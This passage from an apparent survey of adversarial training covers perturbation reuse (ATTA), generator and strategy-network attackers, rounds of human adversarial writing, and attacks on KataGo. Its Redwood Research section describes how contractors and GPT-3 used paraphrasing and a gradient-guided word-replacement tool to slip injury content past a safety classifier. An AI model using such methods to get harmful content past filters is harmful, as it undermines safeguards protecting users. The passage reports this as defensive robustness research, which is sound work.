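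During long training, a large network can also memorize the stored changes, because they stay the same while PGD computes a new change each time a picture comes up. The loss on the stored examples then approaches zero, and so does their influence on the weights. Researchers could delay this by using many frozen networks to make the examples or by replacing the examples regularly, as Szegedy and colleagues did with their pool.

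Wang and Yu replaced the fixed set with a second network, which they trained to generate adversarial changes while the classifier learned to resist them. They report that the classifier withstood transfer attacks about as well as classifiers with ensemble or PGD training. The generated changes stay within the budget, so their loss can't exceed the inner maximum either. But the generator keeps learning, so its changes, unlike stored examples, can adapt to the classifier's current weights.

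## Attackers outside the training loop that keep adapting to the classifier

Several methods fall between training on a fixed set of adversarial examples and running PGD on the current weights. Some keep improving old perturbations, some train a second network as the attacker, and others have people or other AI systems search for new failures in rounds. Within the perturbation budget, these attackers can at best find the inner maximum more reliably or with less computation than PGD, but some exceed the budget or create new inputs.

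### Carrying perturbations over between epochs

PGD training discards each perturbation after one weight update. *Efficient Adversarial Training with Transferable Adversarial Examples* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) tested whether old perturbations were still useful in later epochs. The researchers attacked saved copies of a network from the three preceding epochs and tried the resulting examples on the current network. The examples kept more than 93% of their strength, whether measured by errors or by loss. Examples from networks trained separately with other random seeds transferred less well.

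Small attacks can therefore build up over several epochs. On CIFAR-10, one step per epoch over ten epochs raised the loss as much as a 12-step attack that started from scratch. Zheng and colleagues turned this into a training method called ATTA:

```
δ = a small random change for every picture
for each epoch:
    every 10 epochs, reset δ to a small random change
    for each batch of pictures x with labels y:
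        shift or flip x at random, and δ in the same way
        take k PGD steps from the stored δ, staying within the budget
        update the weights on x + δ
        undo the shift or flip and store δ
```

The reset removes perturbations from early training, when the weights change too fast for old attacks to stay useful. The shifts and flips are standard random data augmentation, and a stored δ needs the same ones as its image to stay aligned with it. Without this alignment, robust accuracy under 20-step PGD fell from 50.96% to 42.55% with k = 1.

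The table shows results on CIFAR-10 with WideResNet-34-10. Ordinary training took 55 minutes.

| Training | Clean accuracy | PGD, 20 steps | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 10 steps | 87.49% | 47.07% | 2,027 |
| ATTA, 1 step | 85.71% | 50.96% | 134 |
| ATTA, 10 steps | 83.80% | 54.33% | 690 |
| TRADES, 10 steps | 84.13% | 56.60% | 2,028 |
| TRADES with ATTA, 1 step | 85.04% | 54.50% | 199 |
| TRADES with ATTA, 3 steps | 84.23% | 56.36% | 320 |
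| TRADES with ATTA, 10 steps | 83.67% | 57.34% | 752 |

One-step ATTA took a fifteenth as long as PGD training, but reuse explains only part of the difference. Ten-step ATTA computes as many gradients per picture as PGD training, yet it took only a third as long. The ATTA networks trained for just 40 epochs, while the PGD network followed its original, probably longer, schedule. Going from ten ATTA steps to one cut the time by another factor of five, which is a better estimate of the saving from reuse.

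The 7-point gain in robust accuracy over PGD training is also misleading. *LAS-AT* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) reports 55.08% accuracy under 20-step PGD for a PGD-trained network of the same design, trained with early stopping. That is slightly above ATTA's best result without TRADES, so the PGD network in the table had probably suffered from robust overfitting. With TRADES, whose published code stops training near the peak, ten-step ATTA gained only 0.7 points. Reuse therefore seems to reach about the same robustness with less computation.

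Zheng and colleagues developed ATTA before AutoAttack existed, and RobustBench has no entry for it. Their ten-step network kept 52.6% accuracy under 100-step PGD, so its robustness was not specific to short attacks. One version of FGSM-PGI, the single-step method that also starts from earlier perturbations, matched PGD training under AutoAttack, which indirectly supports ATTA's robustness.

### A second network that generates the perturbations

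Wang and Yu train a generator alongside the classifier. They credit Baluja and Fischer (2017), among others, with showing that a generator can fool a fixed classifier while keeping the altered pictures close to the originals. Once trained, such a generator needs only the picture and a single forward pass, not the classifier's weights.

If G is the generator, ψ its weights, and its outputs lie between −1 and 1, Wang and Yu's objective for the two networks is

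min over θ of max over ψ of the sum over (x, y) of [ L(θ, x, y) + λ · L(θ, x + ε·G(x), y) ]

They set λ to 1, so the unaltered and altered pictures counted equally. PGD chooses a separate δ for each picture, but the generator has to produce all of them with one set of weights, which makes it a weaker attacker. One of their generators took only the label as input, so it could produce ten patterns, one per class. Those patterns still reduced an undefended CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy from 91.59% to 11.17%. On a PGD-trained classifier, they lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point.

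When both networks updated at the same rate, the classifier tended to overpower the generator. Training then settled at a point where the generator seemed unable to improve, although more gradient steps would have made it stronger. Such a classifier can look robust merely because the generator has stopped learning.

Wang and Yu gave the generator five gradient steps on each batch for every classifier update, and 25 on MNIST. They also added a penalty to the classifier's loss:

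(γ/2) · ‖gradient of the objective with respect to ψ‖²

A large gradient means a small change in the generator would raise the loss a lot. The penalty, with γ = 0.01, steers the classifier away from such weights, which reduces zigzagging between the two networks.

The table gives the results on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/256. All attacks are white-box, and PGD takes ten steps.

| Training | Clean accuracy | FGSM | PGD |
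|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.59% | 57.31% | 1.32% |
| Ensemble adversarial training | 87.17% | 57.91% | 11.35% |
| PGD | 75.30% | 47.63% | 41.16% |
| With a generator | 91.08% | 72.81% | 44.28% |

Training against an adapting generator gave much more white-box robustness than training on fixed examples, and some of that robustness extended to PGD, which was not used in training. The apparent advantage over PGD training is less convincing. The PGD-trained network's clean accuracy of 75.30% is low even for early networks, which suggests a weak baseline. When Wang and Yu tried four other generators, accuracy under PGD was only 33% to 38%. On MNIST, PGD training did better, with 92.92% compared with 87.09%.

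The generator-trained network's accuracy is also 28 points lower under PGD than under FGSM, compared with 6 points for the PGD-trained network. A stronger attack might lower the generator-trained network's score further. AutoAttack could test this, but RobustBench doesn't list the network. The leaderboard does list *Adversarial Defense via Learning to Generate Diverse Attacks* (2019), which also uses a learned attacker, at 34.95%. That is 9 points below Mądry and colleagues' network, though the ResNet-20 it uses is also much smaller.

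### A second network that chooses the attack settings

Jia and colleagues kept PGD as the attack and trained a second network to choose PGD's settings. For each picture, this strategy network selects a budget from 3 to 15 pixel units, a step size from 1 to 6, and 3 to 15 steps. PGD then runs with those settings against the classifier's current weights.

The classifier minimizes its loss on the resulting examples. The strategy network maximizes a score with three terms:

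loss on the attacked picture
− 2 · loss under a standard ten-step attack, after one training step
− 4 · loss on the unaltered picture, after the same training step

The last two terms estimate how useful the example is for training. The first term alone favours the largest budget, which allows every perturbation that a smaller one allows. But an attack that raises the loss a lot may still improve the classifier little, or reduce its clean accuracy.

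Choosing a whole number of steps isn't a smooth operation, so gradients can't pass through it. Jia and colleagues used REINFORCE, a method that samples settings at random and makes high-scoring ones more likely. Early in training, the strategy network used the whole range of budgets. Later it mostly chose large ones, much like hand-designed schedules that gradually raise ε.

On ResNet-18, the first term alone gave 49.06% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, and all three gave 49.89%. Training took 365 minutes, compared with 261 for PGD training. Updating the strategy network as often as the classifier would have taken 1,378 minutes, with slightly lower robust accuracy.

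The next table shows what the strategy network added to three existing methods on WideResNet-34-10, measured with AutoAttack at the usual budget of 8/255.

| Base method | CIFAR-10, base | CIFAR-10, with LAS-AT | CIFAR-100, base | CIFAR-100, with LAS-AT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, early-stopped | 51.69% | 53.58% | 27.86% | 29.03% |
| TRADES | 53.40% | 54.15% | 25.94% | 28.12% |
| Adversarial weight perturbation | 53.90% | 55.52% | 28.86% | 30.77% |

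The gains are 0.75 to 2.2 points, and clean accuracy also rose in every case except TRADES on CIFAR-10. These gains hold under AutoAttack, so the classifier learned more than resistance to the PGD settings used in training. But on RobustBench, the best LAS-AT network of this design has 56.26% robust accuracy, only 0.09 points more than the best one trained with weight perturbation and a fixed attack. With the much larger WideResNet-70-16, LAS-AT reached 57.61%, about half a point more than an earlier network of the same design trained without extra data.

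LAS-AT differs from the other image methods here because many of its training examples exceed the budget used in testing. A classifier that withstands every change of up to 12/255 also withstands every change of up to 8/255, so training on larger attacks can provide a safety margin. But larger changes can also leave a picture that no longer fits its label. Some pictures are already unrecognizable to people after a change of 8/255, and a budget of 15/255 must produce more of them. The strategy network can adjust the budget for each picture, but none of its three terms measures whether a person would still agree with the label.

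### People who write examples for a changing model

People can create new inputs instead of altering existing ones. Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021) studied this in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, using a task in which a model decides whether a sentence follows from a paragraph. They paid crowd workers to write sentences about ten paragraphs, in 20 rounds of 550 sentences each.

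One group of workers wrote sentences without a model. A second group saw the answers of a model that never changed and received a bonus for each sentence that fooled it. For a third group, the researchers retrained the model after every round on all of that group's data. Other workers checked the labels, so a sentence counted as fooling the model only if people could answer it correctly. The third group fooled its model less often as the model improved, while the second group's success rate stayed roughly constant.

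Experts then wrote about 1,000 test sentences without trying to fool any model. In the first four rounds, the model trained on ordinary data was the most accurate on this test. After 20 rounds, the model trained on data written against the changing opponent was the most accurate, at 84.4%, and made 26% fewer errors than the one trained on ordinary data. The model trained on data written against the unchanging opponent came in between, and the differences between all three were statistically significant. People scored 93.2%, so a large gap remained even with about 700 training sentences for each paragraph.

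Data written against the unchanging model still helped, unlike Rivas and Frank's stored attacks, probably because the workers kept writing different sentences. Their data also contained fewer clues that gave away the label than ordinary data. A model given the new sentence without the paragraph predicted the label correctly 75.4% of the time on ordinary data and 69.3% on data written against the unchanging model.

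### Attacking an injury classifier

The expert test shows that adversarial writing improved accuracy on ordinary questions, but it doesn't measure how hard the final model was to fool. Ziegler, Nix and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, measured that directly in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (2022). They trained a classifier to block story continuations in which a character gets injured. A failure was an injury that the classifier let through.

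The researchers started with 166,210 labelled snippets of stories and ran three rounds of attacks. In the first, contractors wrote 1,492 snippets by hand. In the second, GPT-3, a language model, produced 12,514 paraphrases that still passed the classifier. In the third, contractors rewrote 4,904 snippets with a tool that used the classifier's gradients to highlight the most influential words and suggested replacements that would lower the injury score. After each round, the researchers trained a new classifier on a dataset of the same size, with the new snippets replacing some of the original ones.

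The table shows how long contractors needed on average to find one failure.

| Classifier | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Before adversarial training | 20 minutes | 13 minutes |
| After all three rounds | 44 minutes | 26 minutes |

Attacks therefore took about twice as long, but new ones still succeeded. Some of the protection carried over between attack types, since training on the handwritten and paraphrased snippets alone slowed attackers who used the tool. Snippets that fooled the final classifier also fooled the earlier ones nearly as often, so most of the remaining failures were old weaknesses that the three rounds had missed.

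The contractors' later finds were also milder. In a sample of ten finds against the first classifier, the worst implied that a character had lost a hand, while the worst against the final classifier only hinted at a parent's earlier death. But members of the research team attacked the classifier with different tactics and found more serious failures, including direct injuries. The contractors' results therefore overstate the improvement.

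On ordinary stories, the classifiers before and after adversarial training each missed 2 of 2,447 injuries. This is little evidence of whether adversarial training makes ordinary failures rarer, because even the first classifier missed almost no injuries. It missed so few partly because its threshold was very strict, which also made it block about a quarter of the harmless snippets.

### Nine rounds of attack and retraining in Go

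In the board game Go, a program can play both sides, and each game has a clear winner. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested defences for KataGo, an open-source program that plays far better than any person. Earlier researchers had trained an adversary that beat KataGo in 97% of games, even though it loses to human amateurs. The adversary lures KataGo into forming a ring of stones, and KataGo doesn't recognize that the ring is in danger until the adversary captures it. Tseng and colleagues call this a cyclic attack.

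KataGo's developer had already responded by starting a small share of its training games from positions with such rings. The resulting program never lost to the original adversary. Tseng and colleagues then trained new adversaries, which could query KataGo's network but not see its weights.

They also ran a longer contest themselves, with nine rounds. In each round, they first trained the defender until its win rate stopped improving, with 18% of its games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself. They then trained the adversary against the improved defender.

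The table shows how often different adversaries won. KataGo searches through possible continuations before each move, and a visit is one step of that search. KataGo needs only about 64 visits to play at a superhuman level.

| Defender | Adversary | Visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | Original cyclic attack | 4,096 | 97% |
| Added positions, December 2023 | New attack without a ring | 512 | 91% |
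| Added positions, December 2023 | New cyclic attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| Added positions, May 2024 | Larger cyclic attack | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds | Adversary from the last round | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds | Separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds | Separately trained adversary | 4,096 | 4% |

After nine rounds, the defender beat all the adversaries it had trained against. But the final adversary, trained against the finished defender, still won 42% of games even when the defender searched very deeply. The separately trained adversary had seen none of the intermediate defenders and took less than 5% of the computation used to train the final one. It found another cyclic attack, though the defender could largely defeat it by searching longer. The training therefore gave partial protection and made successful attacks harder.

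Most of the new attacks were variations on the old one, with differently shaped rings or different stones inside them. People find these variations about equally easy to handle, but the defender seems to have learned each one separately. Its network type doesn't explain this, because an adapted cyclic attack also won 78% of games against a Go program that Tseng and colleagues trained using a vision transformer.

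The contest was unbalanced here too, because finding attacks took 18 times as much computation as training the defender against them. Some adversaries also got stuck and did poorly, which made the defenders from rounds five, six and eight look more robust than the others, but the final adversary beat those defenders as well. Tseng and colleagues note that defending against any one fixed attack took little computation, so training against a large enough collection of attacks might still produce a robust program. That would require a much faster way to find different attacks.

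### New content compared with new perturbations

PGD could not have found the workers' sentences, the new injuries or the new Go positions by altering existing training examples within a small budget. Wallace and colleagues also trained a different language model, ALBERT, on sentences that workers had written to fool the original one. ALBERT scored 85.8% on the expert test with data from the changing opponent, 84.6% with data from the unchanging one and 83.1% with ordinary data. The sentences therefore also helped a model they were not written to fool, but the advantage of a changing opponent shrank to 1.2 points.

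The other test used existing collections of sentences about other texts. On this test, training on any of the three kinds of new data gave no clear improvement over the model from before the first round. The benefit was limited to the ten paragraphs the workers had written about, just as the defences in Go worked best against attacks close to those in training.

For image classifiers, the closest equivalent would be new pictures chosen because the current network fails on them under attack. This would combine generated pictures with the text experiment's approach of aiming examples at a changing model. That experiment also gives reason for caution, because the sentences written to fool a model cost about twice as much as ordinary ones and were less useful until the collection was large and varied enough.
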